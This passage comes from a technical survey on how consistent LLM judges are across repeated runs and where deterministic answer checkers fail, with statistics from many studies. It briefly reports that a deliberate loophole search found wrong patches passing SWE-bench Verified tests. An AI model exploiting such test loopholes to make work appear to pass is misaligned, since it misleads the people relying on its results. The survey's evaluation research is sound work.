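As the number of runs *R* increases, a test detects more wavering items, so *w* rises, while *c* tends to fall. If every possible split is equally common among the wavering items, *c* is (R + 1)/[3(R − 1)], which is 50% for five runs, 41% for ten and 37% for twenty. Comparisons between studies with different numbers of runs should therefore use only the overall flip rate, whose expected value doesn't depend on *R*.

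Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, introduced two versions of unanimity, which they call total agreement rates:

TARr@N = (items with *N* identical raw outputs) / (all items)

TARa@N = (items with *N* identical parsed answers) / (all items)

TARr counts "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" as different, while TARa counts them as the same. The study tested five models on multiple-choice questions, not as judges, and ran each question ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. In one task, GPT-4o had to identify a humorous edit of a band or film title. It chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but no question produced identical wording in all ten.

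For a judge, TARa is simply the unanimity of its verdicts. TARr is more useful for checking whether a server's deterministic mode works.

The same study reports that accuracy differed by up to 15% between actual runs. It also reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible accuracy, but both of these are calculated from all ten runs together, so the gap is not a difference between two runs. The best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

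Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement between two runs for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of items on which the runs agree. The chance agreement p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each run's verdicts were shuffled at random across the items. If both runs pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of the 100, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If both runs had passed 50 items, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. A low kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many verdicts changed.

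Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, prefer McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. They ran each judge 100 times per question with different random seeds. If the errors in different runs are uncorrelated, omega is

ω = (Σ λ_i)² / [(Σ λ_i)² + Σ θ_i]

where λ_i measures how strongly run *i* reflects the judge's underlying verdict and θ_i is the variance of its error. They argue that agreement between different judges is too unstable to measure reliability. Among three judges, it ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across the 100 runs.

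However, omega describes the combined result of all the runs, so a high omega is little evidence that a single verdict is reliable. If half of the variance in every run were noise, omega would be 0.5 for one run but 100/101, or 0.99, for 100 runs.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs can be enough to estimate the flip rate on a large benchmark. With 500 items and a true flip rate of 5%, about 25 verdicts would differ, and the estimate would have a standard error of about one percentage point. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two runs on items with known answers also set limits on the accuracy of majority voting, in which the judge grades an item several times and the most common verdict wins.

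Finding the individual items that waver takes many more runs. If an item gets its usual verdict with probability *q*, the chance that *R* runs include both verdicts is

1 − [q^R + (1 − q)^R]

If an item departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, the chance that ten runs will include both verdicts is 1 − (0.95^10 + 0.05^10), or about 40%. The chance is 23% with five runs and 64% with twenty, and reaching 95% takes 59 runs. Ten identical verdicts therefore make it very unlikely that the two verdicts are equally probable, but they don't rule out occasional changes. Ayyagari calculates that after only five identical verdicts, the true probability of the other verdict could be as high as about 45%.

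A replay test can also estimate how many runs a majority vote needs to find the judge's usual verdict. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, then drew smaller samples from those 50 trials and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched the full majority 86.6% of the time. It took about three trials to reach 90% on average and 11 to reach 95%.

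The average was 11, but the number of trials needed varied widely between questions. For the 14 easiest questions, three trials were enough to reach 95%. For the other 15, reaching 90% took 15 trials and reaching 95% took more than 50. The paper's abstract mentions 15 trials for these questions but doesn't make clear that this is for 90%.

Near-ties need so many trials because each vote carries little information. If a judge prefers A 70% of the time, a majority of 11 votes will favor A 92% of the time. If it prefers A only 55% of the time, the majority will favor A 63% of the time. These percentages measure how often the majority matches the judge's usual verdict, which may itself be wrong.

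Yagubyan's result also depends on the set-up. The judges ran at a temperature of 1.0 and received the answers in random order, so part of the variation may come from a preference for the first answer. The smaller samples came from the same 50 trials as the reference, so they were more likely to match it than samples from new trials would be.

Sarkar found a more extreme version of this problem in an analysis of how many runs a stable average needs. An average counted as stable if it stayed close to the average of all the runs. There were only five runs, so every case was bound to pass by the fifth, when the two averages were identical. This accounted for 48 of 98 cases. Sarkar concluded that the study couldn't support any claim that a particular number of runs is enough.

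*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) drew samples of one to nine runs from a reference set of ten to see how many runs its safety scores needed to stabilize. The largest gains came between one and five runs. Larger samples again look better than they are because they share more runs with the reference set, but this overlap can't explain much of the improvement over the first few runs.

### Changing something that should not matter

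A replay test keeps the input the same, while a perturbation test changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers. The judge's ordinary variation can also change verdicts during a perturbation test, so the test needs a replay test as its baseline. If 6% of verdicts change when the answers are swapped, but 5% change when the input stays the same, the order probably has little effect.

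*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, includes both. Nine models performed 14 judging tasks, and the researchers compared their original verdicts with those from three tests:

- ten repetitions of the same request;
- ten requests that each contained a different string of 64 random characters, which the judge was told to ignore;
- the same two opposing arguments in both orders.

The random strings changed more verdicts than plain repetition did for all nine models. The rates were 2.4% with random strings and 1.1% with repetition for Claude 4.6 Opus, 9.9% and 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 11.8% and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

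This matters for replay tests because adding a random string can also get past a cache. Ayyagari recommends it only if the provider has no setting to disable caching, since the string itself could cause some of the changes.

The rates in *Jagged Judges* aren't directly comparable with flip rates from other studies. The researchers mostly chose borderline items. On tasks with a five-point scale, they generally counted a change only if the score moved by at least two points. They also used the default temperature for models that don't accept zero.

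Swapping the order of the answers can change a verdict without affecting the flip rate. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari measured a flip rate of 2.86% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the answers in one order and 2.89% in the other. But a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of zero in both orders, so a replay test also needs to check whether the same answer wins in each. In this pilot, the same model won overall in every run.

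The effect of rewording the instructions is harder to interpret. Yagubyan tried two prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials for each prompt and judge. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. But the new prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. On close questions, two sets of 20 trials could also produce different majorities by chance. *Jagged Judges* avoided paraphrases because a small change in the wording of a policy can change what it prohibits.

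Timing can create false effects too. If all the original-order calls run in the morning and all the swapped-order calls run in the afternoon, a change on the server could look like an effect of order. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* used a fixed schedule in its first study and balanced the sequence of calls in a follow-up to address this problem.

### What researchers propose to report

*LLJ Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for describing a judge, including its purpose, final model, complete prompts and cost. It notes that some papers name their judge only as "ChatGPT", without a version, which makes it impossible to set up the same judge again. Other proposals also cover repeated runs:

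| Proposal | Runs | Judges | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | At least 5 | At least 2 families, or limit the claim to the named judge | Every score from every run, the share of wavering items and their flip rate |
| Yagubyan, minimum | At least 10 | No minimum | Majority verdict, minority share and confidence interval for each question |
| Yagubyan, publication | 20 | At least 2 | Pairwise verdicts and separate scores, with kappa |
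| Yagubyan, high stakes | 50 | At least 2 providers | Questions with a minority share above 20%, marked as uncertain |
| Sarkar | No fixed number | No minimum | Raw outputs, dates, and how far rankings depend on the sample and method of analysis |

Yagubyan's numbers look more precise than the evidence supports. The minimum of ten runs is for temperature zero, but it comes from the experiment at a temperature of 1.0. Many current models don't accept temperature zero, so researchers who use them need to report the settings they used. Sarkar's request for raw outputs is probably the most useful item in the table, because other people can use them to calculate any agreement measure, including ones the original researchers didn't consider.

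Fifty runs of a 500-item benchmark would take 25,000 calls. To reduce this number, Yagubyan suggests five to ten trials for every item and 20 to 50 for those that turn out to be borderline. Cutting the first stage to two runs would save more calls but miss too many borderline items. An item whose verdicts split 70/30 in the long run would get the same verdict in both runs 58% of the time. With five runs, all the verdicts would match 17% of the time.

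## What repeated runs of judges have found

Most verdicts stay the same when a judge runs again on the same texts, but the share that changes varies widely between studies. In recent tests of pairwise judges at temperature zero, that share ranges from 0.13% to about 21%. Those two figures come from studies published in autumn 2026, one covering four judges and three leaderboards and the other covering a single judge comparing one pair of models.

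### Four judges on three leaderboards

Ayyagari saved ten models' answers to the Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench prompts and had each judge grade them ten times at temperature zero. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and all four ran on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline, making 5,000 comparisons per run on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10, so Ayyagari counted how often the higher-scoring of two models on a question changed between runs.

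| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench (first turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The table leaves out MT-Bench's second turns because the judges saw them without the first turns. A request such as "revise your previous answer" is hard to grade when the previous answer is missing. Gemini's rate on these turns rose to 7.54%.

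On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. For the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Across all the judges, this disagreement rate on comparisons with varying verdicts was between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many of their verdicts varied at all.

Haiku's rate of 0.13% may be misleadingly low. In the 80-prompt pilot it was 2.9%, about twenty times as high, while Gemini's was 6% to 8%, not much above its rate in the main test. The pilot compared just two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, and read the verdicts from free text, whereas the main test compared ten models with a baseline and required a fixed output format. But the Sonnet judges used the same format as Haiku and still changed their verdicts often. Ayyagari also left caching on, which may have lowered Haiku's rate more than the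 other judges'. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) disabled response caching in *Reliability without Validity*, and their figures for Haiku on MT-Bench imply a flip rate of roughly 6%. They used different pairs of answers, so the comparison is loose, but Haiku's low rate is probably not a fixed property of the model.

About 250 of Gemini's 5,000 Arena-Hard verdicts differed between any two runs. Even so, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. On AlpacaEval, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in four of the ten runs, but their win rates were close, at 39.6% and 39.3%.

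The Sonnet judges were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Sonnet 4.5 had different top threes at least 51% of the time, and two runs of Sonnet 4.6 had different top fives 53% of the time. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, even though it hardly ever changed a verdict. Two models were almost tied for fifth place, so one or two verdicts could decide which was included.

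Ayyagari then estimated how much of the uncertainty in the rankings came from the judge and how much from the choice of prompts. The method, a bootstrap, simulates new benchmarks by drawing 500 prompts at random from the original 500, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each simulated leaderboard used one of the ten verdicts for each comparison. The order of two neighbouring models counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 simulations.

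With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs of models were unresolved. Six were still unresolved after averaging the ten runs, which removes most of the judge's variation. When the prompts stayed fixed and only the runs varied, three were unresolved. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge's variation added at most one unresolved pair to those already unresolved because of the choice of prompts. Adding prompts would therefore improve the precision of these rankings much more than making the judge perfectly repeatable. Ayyagari concludes that a gap of less than three percentage points on Arena-Hard doesn't support a claim that one model is better.

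### One judge and one pair of models

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) studied individual verdicts more closely. Yorke used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard, with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge was GPT-4.1, pinned to one version and run at temperature zero.

As usual on Arena-Hard, the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and gave one of five labels for each order. Yorke converted the labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a win for o3-mini, and zero as a tie.

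Three runs on the same day gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, where 50 means the models are level. But between any two of these runs, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome. Most of them moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% went from a win for one model to a win for the other.

Yorke also tested eight versions of the judge's instructions, running each at least twice. The versions differed in whether they used Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or gave only the label, and whether a sentence described the task as coding assistance. On a rerun, between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed when the judge reasoned first, compared with between 2.0% and 7.0% when it gave only the label.

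Rounding errors can change far fewer tokens in a bare label than in a long text, so we would expect some improvement. However, the label-only version of Arena-Hard's instructions also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and corrects mistakes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing those steps from the effect of removing the reasoning.

The label-only set-up also changed the outcome on 41.6% of prompts compared with the default set-up. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points. A judge that calls more ties can be more consistent simply because it distinguishes less between responses. Yorke had no answer key for most of the prompts, so couldn't tell which set-up was more accurate.

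Repeating each set-up also helped separate the effect of the accuracy-first criteria from run-to-run variation. Switching from the default to these criteria changed the outcome for 26.9% of prompts, but rerunning the two set-ups without any changes gave a different outcome for about 20% on average, so the new criteria account for only about 7 percentage points. Across all 17 runs of the eight set-ups, 26.4% of prompts kept the same outcome.

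### Why the average hardly moves

Between the first two runs of Yorke's default set-up, 105 prompts changed outcome. Of these, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, a net change of seven. If each change were equally likely to favour either model, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about √105, or 10.

There is a simple formula for verdicts that are either a win or a loss. Suppose a model wins a comparison with probability *q* each time the judge runs. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is also the variance of the difference between their results. If the flip rate over *n* prompts is *f*, the typical difference between two runs' win rates is therefore

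√(*f* / *n*)

If 5% of verdicts on 500 prompts flip between two runs, the overall score changes with a standard deviation of one percentage point, assuming flips are independent and equally likely in either direction. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves that standard deviation, even though about four times as many verdicts flip.

The same arithmetic helps explain Ayyagari's result about prompts. With 500 prompts and a 5% flip rate, the judge's variation gives a single run's win rate a standard error of √(0.05/1000), or 0.7 percentage points. The choice of prompts contributes a standard error of about 2 points if the win rate is near 50%.

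A difference of one point can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke scored the three default runs by Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th, and several models ranked near it were within about two points.

The changes also have to go in both directions to cancel out. The label-only instructions shifted the average because they moved far more prompts into ties than out of them.

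The changes gathered near ties. Yorke used one run to measure how far each prompt was from a tie, then used the other two to see how often the outcome changed:

| Distance from a tie | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

If the two labels average exactly zero, moving either one by a single step turns a tie into a win. If both strongly favour the same model, the outcome changes only after they move several steps in total.

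### Why one study found 5% and the other 21%

Yorke's rate is about four times Gemini's in Ayyagari's study. This is probably partly because Yorke deliberately picked a pair of models whose published comparison was close to 50%, while Ayyagari compared ten models of varied strength against older baselines.

Each of Yorke's outcomes also depends on two verdicts. If each verdict had a 10% chance of changing on a rerun, at least one would change for 19% of prompts, although not every change would alter the outcome. Ayyagari took one verdict per comparison and always showed the baseline's answer first.

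The scoring rule affects the rate only slightly. Yorke's rule counts a win when the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers one answer in the other. Counting these cases as ties instead lowers the rate from 21.2% to 19.3%.

Yorke suggests that the output format may matter most, because the label-only rates fall within Ayyagari's range. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the gap by itself. The length of the reasoning might. Under Arena-Hard's default instructions, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, which can be long.

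The judges differ too, but GPT-4.1 isn't always as unstable as in Yorke's study, where its flip rate was 21%. In the study by Norman and colleagues, 97.3% of its verdicts on MT-Bench matched its most common verdict on the same item. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose items have objectively correct answers, 93.5% did. These figures correspond to flip rates of roughly 5% and 11%. All three rates are for the same model at temperature zero, so a flip rate measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the same judge's stability on another.

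### What lowering the temperature achieves

Yagubyan tested two small OpenAI judges on the same 29 questions at temperatures 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The pairwise flip rates, which measure how often two runs disagree, would be up to twice as high. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven questions, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly.

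Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to rounding and batching on the provider's servers. The changes could also come from the random order of the answers, which the temperature test appears to have carried over from the main experiment.

Judges that researchers run on their own machines can be more consistent. Yorke, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found no variation at temperature zero in the open-weight judges they ran locally, but substantial variation at higher temperatures. The temperature-zero result fits the batching explanation, because the machine wasn't processing other users' requests. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also reports low agreement between repeated runs of open-weight judges with sampling on.

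A judge's scores can vary widely between runs while the order of the answers stays much the same. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The answers had three known levels of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The average standard deviation of an answer's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the correlation between the judge's average score and the true level stayed at about 0.88. This was an easy test of ordering, since the levels were far apart and averaging five scores removed much of the noise.

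Tamba examined aisev, the safety-evaluation software that Japan's AI Safety Institute released as open source in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). The program called its judge without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass-or-fail verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time.

Tamba then set the temperature to zero and, in some tests, forced greedy decoding by allowing the model to choose only its most probable token. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even with greedy decoding. The full experiment took 690 calls and covered two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Because the seven items were borderline, the result can't be used to estimate how many verdicts would change in a complete safety evaluation.

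*The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, has the same omission as aisev. It ran its main judge at temperature zero but set no temperature for a second judge that checked the first, so the second judge ran at the default of 1.0. Some of the disagreements between the two could therefore be sampling noise.

### Repeatable judges that depend on answer order

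Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. They set every judge to temperature zero and switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could. For 17 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times with the answers in both orders.

The most repeatable judge on MT-Bench was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. But it had a strong position bias. It chose one position about 69% of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders and an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. On JudgeBench its reliability was 0.979, yet swapping the two answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 on MT-Bench and a milder position bias,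 choosing one position 62.5% of the time.

Norman and colleagues call the combination of high reliability and position bias the consistency-bias paradox, although a judge can be consistent because it keeps favoring the same position. They recommend checking for position bias whenever a judge's reliability exceeds 0.95. Judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, turns a pure position preference into a tie.

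A highly reliable judge can also have little position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability score of 0.974 on JudgeBench, almost the same as Qwen's, but swapping the order of the answers changed only 2.2% of its verdicts. It also agreed best with the correct answers, with a kappa of 0.875 compared with Qwen's 0.289. Their reliability scores alone would have given no reason to choose Opus over Qwen.

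Most judges were less repeatable on harder material. The average reliability of the 17 judges fell from 0.944 on MT-Bench to 0.913 on the harder JudgeBench, and the average share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 9.9% to 17.3%.

### Later dates, other servers and new versions

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent 100 requests that each asked a judge to rank ten candidates, then sent exactly the same requests again at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, even though the model name and all the other details that the provider returned were identical. The researchers had decided in advance that they needed 99 matches.

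A follow-up ruled out "overnight drift", the initial explanation for the judge's inconsistency between replays. Replays matched about as often on the same day (a median of 80.5% of the time) as on different days (80.0%).

Yorke's results follow the same pattern. An early version of the study ran the default set-up in May and again in August, using a model name that wasn't pinned to a version. Outcomes changed for 20.0% of prompts, about the same share as between runs on a single day in October. Without a same-day comparison, ordinary variation in either study could have looked like a change in the model.

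The disagreement rate also depends on whether someone needs the whole ranking, the top candidate or the order of two candidates. The 22% figure is for the whole ranking of ten candidates, where even swapping two neighbours counts as a disagreement. In the same 100 replays, the top candidate changed in 5%, and 1.4% of pairwise orderings changed (64 of 4,500, with 45 pairs per ranking).

Zhu and Zhang tested four providers, and repeated runs disagreed on all of them, with median agreement ranging from 74% to 88%. Running a model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels reduced disagreement while the server was quiet, but simultaneous requests increased it 8.4-fold. This is surprising, since batch invariance is meant to stop other requests from affecting the result. A judge should therefore be rerun under realistic load before anyone relies on a deterministic mode.

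Moving the judge to a new model version can have a larger effect, and this can happen without notice if the judge's name is an alias. In Ayyagari's results, going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard, and the average MT-Bench score fell from 8.33 to 7.64. Anyone who compared scores from before and after such a switch could conclude that models had become worse when their answers hadn't changed.

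*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the boundary between days and at the end, to catch silent changes in the judges. The check also showed that one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had stopped answering. Its provider had reclassified it as a legacy model after it scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. The researchers had ruled out substitutes in advance, so the English half of that judge's comparison was lost.

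Published averages can be easier to reproduce than individual verdicts. Yorke's May run, scored with Arena-Hard's method, gave GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%, close to the benchmark's published 48.6%. Despite the similar scores, the reruns suggest that many individual verdicts would not have matched.

Ayyagari also checked 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one or a company's larger model beating its smaller one. These orderings came mainly from companies' own product tiers, model generations and public leaderboards, so this wasn't a test of published judge results. Twelve held in all ten runs of Gemini, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. In three of the seven failures, the judges disagreed about the winner, and in two, a single judge's verdict changed between runs. In the other two, every judge preferred the model expected to lose.

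### Are changed verdicts on near-ties harmless?

These results may hardly matter if a judge changes its verdict only when the answers are about equally good. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested judges that pick the safer of two answers, makes this argument using the model's scores. Slight numerical noise can change a vote only if the scores for the two choices were already close, so a changed vote may simply mean that the judge rates the answers as similarly safe. The paper still recommends repeating the runs and averaging them.

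There is good evidence that many changes are of this kind. Yorke found three prompts where both answers passed the available checks. Across the set-ups in May, the judge called each prompt a win for GPT-4.1 mini at least once, a win for o3-mini at least once, and a tie the rest of the time. A verdict naming either model the winner on these prompts would have meant little.

Zhu and Zhang found an extreme case earlier in their project, when a judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. For about 84% of the problems, the four were either all correct or all wrong. Repeating a measurement typically moved the estimate by 0.007, while the smallest gap between two solutions was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with a simulated 500 samples per estimate, which would have required 748,000 calls, the ranking missed their stability target in all 500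 simulations because there was so little difference between the solutions.

Answers that a judge finds hard to separate can still differ in quality. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples. o3-mini's program passed all three, and GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three. In May, the default judge declared a decisive win for the failing program, and in August the same set-up reversed the verdict. The May verdict was plainly wrong, though a single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

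The objection mostly holds when the goal is to rank models. If two answers are equally good, picking the winner at random gives each model half a win on average, and the errors largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. The remaining uncertainty matters mainly for models close together in the ranking, which a leaderboard can report as tied.

When a judge grades a single answer as pass or fail, the same answer can pass in one run and fail in the next. Unlike a changed preference between two answers, this can't be explained by the answers being equally good. If an evaluation has a 50% chance of passing a borderline system, a developer who runs it three independent times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass. Reporting only that pass would make random variation look like evidence of safety.

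Regression tests, in which developers check whether an update has made any answers worse, have a similar problem. Between Yorke's first two default runs, the verdicts on 49 prompts shifted against GPT-4.1 mini, although neither model's answers had changed. A developer who trusted those verdicts could spend days searching an update for the cause of 49 failures it didn't produce.

The effect on preference labels depends on how developers use them. Each label records which of two answers won, and developers train reward models on large numbers of labels to predict which answers deserve more reward. Random labels on near-ties mostly add noise, which more data can reduce, but if a slight preference for one style decides the near-ties, the reward model may learn that style. Yorke raises the possibility that labels on equally correct answers train models to favor presentation over quality, but didn't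 test it. A developer who discards ties would also lose more than twice as many comparisons with Yorke's label-only judge as with the default one.

The objection is weakest for safety flags, where one missed transcript can matter more than the average. If a judge flags a dangerous transcript in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it. Running the judge three times and sending the transcript to a person if any run flags it cuts that chance to 6.4%, provided the runs are independent. This also causes more false alarms, since a harmless transcript that the judge flags 10% of the time would reach a person 27% of the time.

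## What deterministic checks guarantee and where they go wrong

A deterministic check doesn't sample or depend on a shared model server, so it avoids the main causes of verdicts changing between runs. But it also repeats its mistakes. A mathematics checker that rejects the answer "0.5." because of the full stop will reject it on every run, and a test suite that misses a bug will keep missing it.

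### Rules for format and wording

IFEval's programs check only surface features of a response: keywords, length, language, capital letters, punctuation, opening and closing phrases, and formats such as bullet points. Each program takes the response and a few parameters and returns true or false. If the instruction is to mention the keyword "AI" at least three times, the program counts the matches and returns true if there are three or more.

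Even rules this simple can reject a response that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the extra asterisks make an exact search fail. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. The loose check tries the original response and the seven versions it can make by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or a combination of these. The response passes if any version passes.

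This lets the bold postscript pass, along with responses that begin with a line such as "Sure, here it is:". It can also pass a response that breaks a word limit, because deleting a line may bring the rest under the limit.

The score also depends on how the benchmark counts prompts with several instructions. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% under the strict rule when a prompt passed only if the response followed every instruction in it. The same responses scored 85.4% under the loose rule when each instruction counted separately, and both scores are repeatable.

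### Matching an answer with a key

Suppose the key is "0.5" and a response ends with "The probability is 1/2." An answer matcher works in three steps:

1. It extracts the answer. A program that takes the last number in the response may read "1/2" as two numbers and extract only the 2. One that takes everything after the last "is" extracts "1/2." with the full stop.
2. It normalises the extracted text by removing spaces, final punctuation and formatting marks. This turns "1/2." into "1/2".
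3. It compares the result with the key. As strings of characters, "1/2" and "0.5" are different, so the simplest matcher fails the answer. A numerical matcher divides 1 by 2, gets 0.5 and passes it. An algebra program subtracts one answer from the other, finds a difference of zero and also passes it.

A correct answer can therefore fail at any of the three steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that fails at the comparison step, marking 12/36 as wrong because the key is 1/3.

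Other equivalences depend on the subject or the question. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected "4.9 N·m" on a physics problem whose answer key was "4.9 J". A joule is a newton metre, so the answer was right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case in which the key is π/4 and the model answers 45°. The two are equal if the question asks for an angle, but a program that compares only the two answers has no access to the question.

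### Running code against tests

For programming tasks, the check runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the program gave the right outputs for those inputs. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the tests use the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 5), a program that always returns the second number passes both tests even though it is wrong.

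Benchmarks have had this problem on a large scale. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems, lowered measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. They also report that a deliberate search for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks with a loophole, and models that aren't looking for one would presumably find it less often.

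Adding tests doesn't make every verdict correct. The original tests of MBPP, another set of basic programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests had wrongly rejected the rest.

### The exact guarantee

The verdict of a deterministic check depends on four things:

verdict = f(text, code, configuration, environment)

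If all four stay the same, so does the verdict. The configuration includes the choice of strict or loose scoring, the extraction method and the numerical tolerance. The environment includes the library versions, locale, clock and machine speed.

Some programs that people call deterministic aren't fully deterministic. IFEval's language check uses langdetect, an open-source program that draws random numbers when it estimates a text's language. Its answer for a short or ambiguous text can therefore change between runs unless the user fixes the seed.

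The guarantee holds even when a language model writes the code. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote rules for screening company founders, and those rules gave the same result each time they ran on structured records.

An open-weight judge run deterministically can offer a similar guarantee. But people can read a check's code and predict some of its errors, which nobody can do by reading a judge's billions of parameters.

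### Four configurations, four scores

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how much a checker's results depend on its code and configuration. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Each checker then compared the rewritten answers with the originals. Any rejection was therefore an error, so nobody had to label the results.

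| Checker | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of text, number and algebra comparisons | 31,266 | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

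The totals differ because Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is supposed to handle. The range from 53.8% to 95.2% therefore doesn't strictly compare the checkers on identical answers, although the paper describes it that way. The last two rows allow a stricter comparison between two settings of the same library, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of a shared set of 31,266 rewrites.

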